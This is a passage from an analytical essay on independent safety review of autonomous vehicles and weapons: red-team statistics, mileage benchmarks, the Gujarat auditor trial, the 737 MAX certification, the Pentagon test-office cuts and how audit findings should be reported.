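The company can estimate *d* by letting the team attack something with known flaws, such as an older version of the truck. HACMS had a version of this check, because its red team broke into the original vehicles before failing to break into the rebuilt ones. Simple incompetence is therefore unlikely to explain the later failure. But the rebuilding had removed the easy flaws, so the team was probably less likely to find any that remained.

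The prior probability of a serious flaw matters just as much. The HACMS attackers found serious weaknesses in every original vehicle, so a prior of 90% might be reasonable for software not designed to resist attack. With that prior, there would still be a 73% chance of a serious flaw if the strong team found nothing. An attack that finds nothing therefore gives the most confidence when other evidence already suggests that the system is secure. In HACMS, the proofs had ruled out many kinds of flaw before the attackers started.

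Hiring a second team can help. If it also finds flaws 70% of the time, independently of the first, two clean results lower the estimated risk of a flaw from 30% to about 4%. But if both teams use the same tools and miss the same flaws, the second result adds almost nothing, and the estimate stays near the 11% that followed the first.

### Estimating the flaws that neither team found

When two teams do find flaws, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

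Suppose two teams examine a truck separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, the truck has about 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6) out of an estimated 20, so about four remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If only five flaws had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 24, with seven unfound. With seven on both lists, the total would be about 17, with two unfound.

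The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. But both teams will probably find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. If the truck had another 10 flaws in a radio chip that neither team could examine, the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, and 14 flaws would remain unfound instead of four.

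The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the cameras and the other on the network, they may find few of the same flaws even if together they have found nearly all of them. The company should therefore give both teams the same task when it wants an estimate, and divide the work between them when it mainly wants to find more flaws.

The formula doesn't work if both teams find nothing, because it would divide zero by zero. But the company can use it on an earlier version that still has flaws. In the example, the first team found six of the second team's 10 flaws and the second found six of the first team's 12, so their detection rates are roughly 60% and 50%. After the repairs, the company can use these rates for *d* when it interprets a clean result, though it should lower them if the remaining flaws are likely to be harder to find.

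### RAND's 275 million miles

Sceptics who prefer measured operation to attacks face a similar calculation. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used the same formula as for the 30 attacks, with miles instead of attempts. For confidence level *C* and a probability *R* of completing each mile without a failure, the number of miles needed without a failure is:

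*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R*, the probability of driving a mile without a death, is 0.9999999891. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles (*n*) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least this reliable. Kalra and Paddock then considered more realistic cases in which some crashes happen.

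| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

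The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. By 2016, Google's self-driving cars, which later became Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that year that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on the market.

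Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June, close to the first of those distances, though it drove them after deployment, while running its service. By October it was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it has almost certainly passed 275 million. It had already driven far more than the 161 million miles in the table for injuries, and its injury record compares well with that of human drivers.

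The evidence on deaths is weaker. The figure of 275 million miles applies only if there were no deaths, and the distance driven doesn't establish that. If Waymo's cars had been involved in one death, the same method would require about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise this to nearly 580 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is for showing a 20% improvement over human drivers, and Waymo would need about another 55 years to reach it at 50 million miles a quarter. If the cars were involved in half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, their formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo could reach in roughly four years at that pace.

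Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, thinks the whole approach has become less useful. Koopman shares Reimer's concern that software updates make old miles less relevant, and adds that changes on the roads can too. At Waymo's current pace, a release that stays in use for one month covers about 17 million miles, which is enough to reveal a large rise in injuries but far too few to measure deaths. A company can combine the miles from several releases only if it has some reason to think the updates did not make the cars more dangerous.

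The human benchmark is also hard to choose. Koopman notes that human crash rates vary widely with conditions, which gives companies an incentive to pick a flattering comparison. Waymo also now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be killed, so a comparison of deaths per mile should account for the empty miles, perhaps by counting deaths outside the vehicle separately.

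Koopman's last objection is that a good average can hide concentrated risks, as the pooled score for Waymo's simulated scenarios would have hidden the problem with cyclists. Looking at each group of road users separately avoids this but leaves fewer crashes to count in each group.

### How proof, operation and attack fit together

The ground vehicle crash that Draper's team caused shows how one method can correct another. Suppose engineers prove that a truck will always brake in time to avoid a stationary obstacle, assuming it can decelerate at 6 m/s². At 20 metres per second (45 mph), it needs about 33 metres to stop. On a wet road, it may decelerate at only 4 m/s² and need 50 metres. The proof is still valid, but the truck will hit an obstacle it first detects 40 metres away.

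A red team could find this problem by placing an obstacle on a wet track. Engineers could also find it by comparing records of hard braking in ordinary service with the assumption in the proof. They could then enter the correct figure and rerun the proof to see whether the truck needs to slow down in rain. Only the proof could show that the correction works at every speed the truck is allowed to travel.

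Fisher and colleagues give a real example from CompCert, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer chip. Researchers had proved that its main translation steps were correct. John Regehr and his colleagues then tested a range of such programs with randomly generated code and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were all in an unproved part or in the assumptions about the hardware. The testers found none in the proved steps, even after about six years of computing time. The tests supported the proof and showed what it did not cover. The developers then proved the part that had failed.

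| | Proof | Measured operation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | A stated property holds for every input, if the assumptions are true | How often harm occurs in the conditions that the fleet has met | A particular weakness exists, and what an attacker needs to exploit it |
| Main gap | Wrong specifications, false assumptions and tasks that nobody can specify exactly | Very rare harms, new conditions and attacks that nobody has tried yet | Flaws that the attackers miss, and the rate of ordinary failures |
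| How the other methods help | Attackers look for false assumptions, and road data can correct them | Proof can rule out some rare failures, and attackers can cause others on purpose | Proof removes many of the easier flaws, and road data shows which failures are common |
| After a software update | Engineers run the proofs again and repair any that fail | The new version has to build up its own record | The team repeats its old attacks and looks for new ones |

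Klein and colleagues describe the red team's role similarly. Although they had proofs for the critical parts, they wanted people with all the code and documents to attack the Little Bird, partly to uncover assumptions that the researchers had missed. Anyone relying on proof alone would have skipped that step and might never have learned about the geofence or the ground vehicle's brakes.

Learned perception is harder to cover with this combination, but proof can still limit the damage from its errors. HACMS engineers built the geofence as a separate monitor that could override the rest of the software if the aircraft tried to leave its permitted area. A truck could have a similar monitor that enforces a maximum speed or keeps it on approved roads, whatever the learned software decides. The monitor would be simple enough for engineers to specify exactly and prove correct. But it could not detect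 that the truck had overlooked a pedestrian, so the developer would still depend on road data and on attackers who try to hide pedestrians from the software.

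## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer

The reliability of a clean report also depends on whether the team reports everything it finds. Suppose the strong red team, which finds 70% of serious flaws, leaves out half of its findings because it hopes the company will hire it again. Its reports then include only 35% of serious flaws. If 30% of designs are flawed, about 22% of the designs it reports as clean are flawed, instead of 11%, which makes its clean reports about as reliable as the weak team's.

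People disagree about how often reviewers soften bad news for a developer that chose them, pays them and can replace them. Critics of paid review expect this to happen. Defenders reply that an audit firm depends on its reputation and can lose its accreditation for a false report. They add that a developer will show more to a firm it trusts.

The argument from reputation depends on whose opinion matters to the reviewer. In Koopman's example of the assessor under pressure, the head of engineering also threatens to ruin the assessor's reputation so that they never work in the industry again. If only a few developers buy reviews, a reputation for strictness could lose a review firm more work than it brings in.

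### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

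The system had professional safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some.

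The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose which plants would follow new rules.

| | Usual rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
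| Who checked the readings? | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the repeats |

Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings in both groups. Under the usual rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

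Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. This counts against the argument that reputation keeps reviewers honest, because each firm had the same name and the same certificate to lose under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues note that under the usual rules, a reputation for leniency helped a firm win clients.

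The trial doesn't show that changing who pays is enough. The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor can take a higher fee and still accept a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Repeating the readings helps less if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor will still do careless work if the fee doesn't cover the work required.

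### What carries over to autonomous software

The colleges could check an auditor by measuring the same pollutants at the same place, typically about ten days later. A second team could check parts of a vehicle review in a similar way, for example by measuring a truck's stopping distance on a wet track or counting how many pedestrians the software detects in a fixed set of recordings. The developer would need to keep a copy of the release. But much of a safety-case review is judgement, so a bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer might encourage conventional opinions instead of accurate ones.

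Spot checks also work better when each auditor does many jobs. If an auditor files false readings at ten plants, and each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit is 89%. A firm that reviews two truck developers a year would face only a 36% chance. With so few reviews, a regulator would probably have to repeat part of every one.

The size of the effect may not carry over either. Many of the Gujarat auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost. Waymo's auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent months on its work and has a large international business to protect. Evidence from credit ratings is closer to this case, though it doesn't come from a randomised trial. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency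 seemed to have more business at stake, which suggests even an established firm may favour an important client.

Based on this evidence, paid vehicle reviews are probably somewhat lenient, but there is no good estimate of how lenient. Even honest reviews might not make vehicles safer by themselves. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution under a regulator that often punished violations, but many vehicle audits aren't backed by such a regulator.

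### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main case involving safety-critical software. The aircraft had pilots, but a function called MCAS could push its nose down without their command. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators suspected that in each crash a single faulty sensor had sent MCAS data wrongly indicating that the aircraft was about to stall, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

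The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved the design in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Under this arrangement, some of a manufacturer's employees check designs and approve changes on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. The FAA decides which approvals to delegate. Delegation gives the work to people who know the aircraft and can easily talk to its designers, the advantage that defenders claim for paid reviewers.

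In June 2019 the FAA set up a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel published its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, that October.

The panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also found that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's proposals for certifying MCAS because the agency had assigned too few specialists and they knew too little about the function. A regulator that relies on the developer's description to decide what to check can easily delegate reviews it should do itself.

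AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. One engineer can approve a sensor and another the mechanism that moves the tail, without either asking what happens if the sensor is wrong and the software keeps acting on its readings. The FAA's later review (2021) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

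The 737 Max case gives each side some support. Boeing's employees had the knowledge but worked under pressure, while the FAA's specialists were outside Boeing but knew too little. The case can't show how often delegation fails, because no fully independent team reviewed the same aircraft for comparison. Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* also noted that the panel didn't require its members to agree, so some of the findings may be minority views.

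Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Large aircraft makers still choose and pay the employees who act for the FAA, but the FAA must now approve each one, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Before the FAA delegates work on critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command and whose failure could be very dangerous.

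### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss the reviewer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer, such as TÜV SÜD at Waymo | The developer | The developer | The developer, at least by hiring another firm next time | The auditor may soften findings to keep the client |
| Regulator's own staff, such as the FAA's specialists | The regulator | The public, or the industry through fees | The regulator's managers | There may be too few experts, who then rely on the developer's account |
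| Separately funded government test office, such as the Pentagon's | The president appoints the director, with the Senate's consent | Congress, after a separate budget request | The president can remove the director, and the defence secretary has cut the staff | The department whose weapons it judges can shrink it |
| Pooled fund with assignment, as in Gujarat | Whoever runs the pool, at random | The pool | Whoever runs the pool | There may be too few qualified firms |

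For driverless trucks, a regulator could charge every developer a fee per vehicle and use the money to pay reviewers from an approved list. A developer could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest, but could not choose its own reviewer. The Gujarat study doesn't show whether an industry would accept such a fee, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

The number of qualified firms is a bigger problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only three firms can review driving software, each will be tempted to go easy on a developer that might hire it for consulting work next year, and random assignment won't remove that temptation. US law already restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to companies they audit, and a pool of vehicle reviewers would need a similar rule.

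### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The military services run most of the tests, and the office oversees them. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

On paper, the office has all three kinds of independence that NASA describes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, its director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can speak to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval. The director can send observers to tests and see any department record needed for the work. A president who removes the director must tell Congress why. The law also requires "sufficient professional staff", but doesn't specify a number.

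On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. The table adds up the civilian positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

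| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the original staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people on staff, including 82 civilians, while Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gave 126 authorised civilian positions. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilian positions and has regained only some of them. Staffing has recovered most in cyber and space, and least in land warfare. The office also closed the directorate that covered emerging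 technologies.

The number of weapons programmes under its oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole fall. Even with the shorter list, there were nearly four programmes per civilian position in January 2026, up from about three before the cuts. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. The order also interrupted a support contract, which disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

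Supporters of the cuts have a case. At a July hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), one senator said the office had become an "excessive bureaucratic obstacle" and the order had returned it to its original purpose. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. GAO reported a greater risk of undocumented shortfalls in weapons, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, however, because fewer people are looking for such shortfalls.

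Congress has pushed back but has not fully restored the staff. The defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Congress also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, which was overdue in May 2026. By the end of July the director's office had taken its annual reports off its public website. 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026) attributes the removal to a fear that enemies could use AI to exploit the data. In August Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded answers about the missing reports, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

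The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a repository for test data. Another proposal could weaken the separation between buyer and tester. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a new command for autonomous systems, which would have special testing powers and limited authority to buy drones. If the command used its own tests to justify its purchases, the test office's second opinion would matter more.

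Public funding protected the office from defence contractors, but not from the head of the department whose weapons it judges. The office would be harder to cut if it had a legal minimum number of staff, or a budget tied to spending on weapons, rather than a promise of "sufficient" resources.

### Whether independence costs knowledge and access

The strongest argument for developer-paid reviewers is that outsiders may know less and have less access to information. The FAA's specialists on the 737 MAX knew too little, and the outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had to reconstruct much of what the developer could have told them.

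A reviewer's access to information doesn't have to depend on who pays, because the law can require it. Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit even when they had not chosen the auditor. In the Toyota lawsuits, Barr saw code that NASA's team had not received. But a legal right to information isn't always enough. The Pentagon's test office was entitled to the department's test data but had trouble getting it for two months because a contractor managed the system that held it.

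A reviewer's knowledge of the system is harder to secure by law than independence. Suppose a reviewer hired by the developer knows the system well and finds 70% of serious faults, but reports only 60% of those, so the report contains 42% of the serious faults. An assigned reviewer who finds 50% and reports 90% of those would report 45%. If the assigned reviewer finds only 40%, the report would contain 36%, making it less complete than the hired reviewer's. At these reporting rates, the assigned reviewer has to find at least two-thirds as many faults as the hired one to be worth using.

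These numbers are invented, and researchers don't appear to have measured either rate for autonomous vehicles. But the example suggests keeping an assigned reviewer on the same system long enough to learn it. Gujarat's three-year limit would be a reasonable starting point, with a month or two of overlap so the outgoing reviewer can brief the next one.

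## What the report should say and who can act on it

Reviewers who know a system well and have no stake in the result can still write a report that does little to help anyone decide whether to deploy the system. Regulators, customers and insurers usually did not watch the tests and can't repeat them, so they depend on the report.

| What the report should state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
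| Exact version tested, including hardware, software and any trained model | The result may not hold for the version that goes into service |
| Scope and exclusions | Readers may assume that the reviewers examined everything, including parts they never saw, such as the monitor chip in Toyota's Camry |
| Threat model | A failed attack by people playing vandals reveals little about a foreign army |
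| Access level | A flaw found with the source code may be hard for a stranger to find, and a clean result without the code may reflect the attackers' ignorance |
| People and time | Two people in a week will probably find less than six people in three months |
| Failed attempts as well as successful ones | Five successes in six attempts are very different from five in 500 |
| Effort per success | The cost of finding and repeating an attack determines who could afford it |
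| Severity | One fault that could kill somebody matters more than ten that waste fuel |
| Repairs and retests | "Fixed" may mean only that engineers changed the code, not that anyone attacked it again |
| Unresolved dissent | An agreed conclusion can hide an objection from the reviewer who knew the most |
| Who could edit the text | A developer who can delete findings can make a bad result look clean |

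The reviewers should know the first four items before they start, so recording them takes almost no effort. Writing them down in advance also makes it harder to narrow the scope quietly after a bad result. Dissent and editing rights are more awkward to include because they may embarrass the developer or the reviewers.

### Two reports of the same drone test

Suppose a company wants to carry blood samples between hospitals by drone. The drone finds its landing pads by looking for a printed marker. The company hires a red team to find out whether somebody on the ground could make it land elsewhere. The team could write this invented report:

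> An independent red team extensively tested the drone in a range of attack scenarios. The drone resisted most attacks. The team found one area for improvement, which the developer has addressed. The results support the developer's plan to begin deliveries.

Or it could write this one:

> We tested the Heron 3 drone with software version 4.2.1, in dry weather and daylight. Four of us worked for 15 days, playing vandals who had $2,000 and a drone to practise on but no source code. We had no permission to jam GPS, and we did not attack the control room. We tried three attacks, 20 times each. Shining a laser into the camera and sending false radio commands never worked, but a printed copy of the landing marker brought the drone down in 14 of 20 flights. In 20 flights without an attack, it always landed on its pad. Two of us spent six days and $300 designing the copy, which takes a minute to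 put in place. The drone weighs 11 kg and could seriously injure somebody beneath it. The developer then changed the software to check each marker's position against a map. With this new version, 4.2.2, the drone landed on our copy in 1 of 20 flights. On our last day we moved the copy closer to a real pad, and the drone landed on it in two of three flights. The developer has not fixed this. It considers the remaining risk low because staff would notice the copy. Three of us disagree, because nobody watches the pads at weekends. The developer corrected factual errors in this report but could not change our conclusions.

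Every factual statement in the first version is defensible. The drone resisted 46 of the 60 attacks in the main trials, or 77%, so "most" is accurate. But that average combines two useless attacks with one that worked 70% of the time, and a real vandal would use the one that worked. The developer "addressed" the problem by changing the software, but the team defeated the new version within a day. Even for the original attack, one success in 20 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

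A hospital manager who reads the second version can fence off the pads, pay somebody to watch them at weekends, or wait for another repair. The manager also knows that the test provides no evidence about jamming or night flights. The second version is still less than a page long, so lack of space doesn't justify the first.

### Four ways to disclose a result

Reviewers can write a usable report that the public never sees. Waymo (2025) presented its outside audits as evidence that it leads the industry in safety, but its announcement gave the company's own summary rather than the auditor's full findings. While Lloyd Austin was defence secretary, the Pentagon gave officials and lawmakers a fuller version of its annual weapons testing report than it gave the public. According to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*, Senator Elizabeth Warren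 objected that limiting the public version might hinder efforts to fix safety and effectiveness problems.

| Practice | Example | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Draper's final report on HACMS, which describes vulnerabilities that remained | Methods, findings and limits | Attackers can read it too |
| Company's summary | Waymo's announcement of its TÜV SÜD audits | Who did the audit, what it covered and the favourable conclusion | The company chooses what to leave out |
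| Restricted report with a public digest | The Pentagon's annual testing report under Austin | General results with less detail | Outsiders can't tell whether officials withheld a detail for security or to avoid embarrassment |
| Classification | The Pentagon test office's annual assessment of missile defence | That the assessment exists | Only people with clearance can check whether anyone acted on it |

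### What Gatik promised and what it published

Gatik runs driverless trucks between warehouses and shops. In October 2024 it announced that TÜV SÜD would assess its safety case, while Edge Case would help with its development and safety engineering. The assessment covered more than 700 "safety portfolios", and Gatik promised to complete it before running trucks at scale with nobody on board. Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit* reported that the auditors would also recheck results from test tracks and public roads.

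Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* reported that the findings "will be made public", but Gatik itself promised only to share information on its progress before the driverless launch. That did not commit it to publishing the audit.

The first results came in an April 2025 press release that Gatik soon replaced. The table compares the original (Gatik, 2025) with the corrected version (Gatik, 2025).

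| Subject | Original release | Corrected release |
|---|---|---|
| What TÜV SÜD did | "Independently validated" two phases of the assessment | "Independently assessed" Gatik's "methodological approach" to them |
| Status of the work | Gatik had "successfully closed" two pillars of its framework | TÜV SÜD had "successfully reviewed" two pillars |
| Conclusion | "Substantial rigor and compliance" with TÜV SÜD's requirements | A "preliminary assessment" that served as a "progress checkpoint" |
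| Industry standards | No explanation of how far Gatik still had to go | "A pathway for future compliance" |

Gatik attributed the correction to "multiple revisions" and didn't say who had asked for them. The corrected release still quoted the chief executive calling the work an "independently-validated audit". Gatik's blog post that month, *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025), called the result a "flawless progress report". It listed the subjects TÜV SÜD had reviewed, but no faults, open questions or test results. A preliminary review of a company's approach can't show that its trucks are flawless, or even that its safety case is finished.

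In January 2026, Gatik (2026) announced that it had been running driverless trucks since mid-2025. It had started after an independent review of "critical components" of its safety framework. Gatik did not name the reviewers or say whether they had closed all 700 portfolios. It also cited "rigorous review" by state and federal regulators, but its federal examples were briefings.

Gatik shared some information on progress, as promised, but does not appear to have published TÜV SÜD's report or a list of its findings. Outsiders can't tell whether Gatik kept the more important promise to finish the assessment first.

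Gatik's driving record can't substitute for the full audit. The company reported 60,000 driverless orders "without incident", but only a little over 10,000 driverless miles on public roads. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for cars, a driver would average about 0.04 injury crashes over that distance, so even an ordinary driver would almost certainly have had none. By August the company had completed 85,000 orders and planned to grow from dozens of trucks to thousands (Wasson, 2026, *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands*). A retailer or insurer deciding whether to support that growth would have good reason to ask for the full audit.

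### How the Pentagon's test office reports results

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has published far more about weapons than Gatik has about its trucks. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) separates whether a system performed well from whether the test was good enough to tell. Company summaries often merge these two questions.

The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the shortfalls included tests of a version that differed from the one in service, poor simulations and too little data. The office also noted limits such as networks that cyber testers were not allowed to attack. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, it had too little data from early testing to reach at least one of its main judgements. The table covers only the systems the office could judge.

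| Judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable for use, including reliability and safety | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive the threats tested | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The numbers for 2025 are too small to show a trend, but a reader can see that many weapons did badly. An appendix contains comments from the heads of the armed services, so they can disagree in public without rewriting the testers' conclusions.

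Uncrewed and autonomous systems have no separate chapter, so readers must look for them among the individual programmes. One entry, DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, covers a tanker aircraft that operators direct from a control station. The Navy had planned to decide on production after an assessment that included the first sea trials. After delays, it decided in December 2022 to rely instead on data from 2019–2021, which came from a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for.

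DOT&E called this testing inadequate. The prototype had a different fuel system, internal structure and communications from the Navy's aircraft, and Boeing had flown it with a different ground station. Nobody from DOT&E had observed the flights. DOT&E concluded that it had too little data to judge whether the MQ-25 was effective, suitable or survivable. A company summary could truthfully have described two and a half years of testing without mentioning these problems.

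### Whether publishing flaws helps attackers

Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can save attackers months of work, especially if a whole fleet runs the same software. In July 2026, the Pentagon removed 25 years of its test office's unclassified reports from its website, arguing that AI tools could combine harmless-looking facts into something dangerous, according to *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*.

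That is a reasonable concern about future reports, but a poor reason to hide old ones that foreign governments have had years to copy. The watchdog group POGO found that on 17 August the files were still at their old addresses on the department's website, although the links to them were gone. An intelligence service could still get them, so removing the links mainly inconvenienced ordinary readers.

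POGO also argues that the removal appears to break the law, which requires an unclassified annual report to be published online. The law already allows for secrets. Senator Warren's office points out that if the director classifies or restricts a report, Congress must receive an unrestricted version at the same time.

The main danger of secrecy is that a developer can leave a flaw unrepaired without anyone outside noticing. In its 2018 survey of weapons, GAO avoided this by reporting how few known weaknesses one programme had repaired while withholding the details. Congress could then ask about repairs, and the report did not show attackers how to exploit the weaknesses.

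A hypothetical example shows when a publication deadline is worth the risk. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering a flaw on their own. If nobody else knows about the flaw, the developer takes two years to repair it, and attackers have a 38% chance of finding it first. If reviewers will publish the details after three months and the developer repairs the flaw just in time, that chance falls to about 6%. But assume that attackers will certainly use the published details if the developer misses the deadline. The deadline reduces the overall risk only if developers miss it less than about 35% of the time.

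Reviewers can improve these odds by immediately publishing the number of flaws, their severity and their repair status, and publishing the technical details later. In the drone example, hospitals need to know that a copied marker still works near a pad, but not how to design the copy. If the developer can't repair the flaw in time, it can ground the drones before the details come out. A hospital that relies on the drones for urgent samples may need a longer deadline.

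### Standard reports for AI flaws and outside evaluations

Researchers who study general AI models have tried to standardise how people report flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most systems collected a model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it, details developers need to repair the flaw. A truck maker would have the same problem with a complaint that named the truck but not the software release.

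Longpre and colleagues propose a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and the later questions depend on the answers. This follows their 2025 argument for defining flaws broadly, to include safety problems that have not yet hurt anyone. The person reporting can send one machine-readable report to several developers, security agencies and databases. For vehicles, this could help when several manufacturers use the same obstacle-detection software.

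They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried prototypes of the form on real flaws they had found. But they have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that a central collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Their system stores no reports centrally, although the organisations that receive reports may store them that way.

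A flaw form can't replace a red-team report, because people don't usually file a form when an attack fails. A database might list 500 flaws for one truck and five for another only because more people attacked the first.

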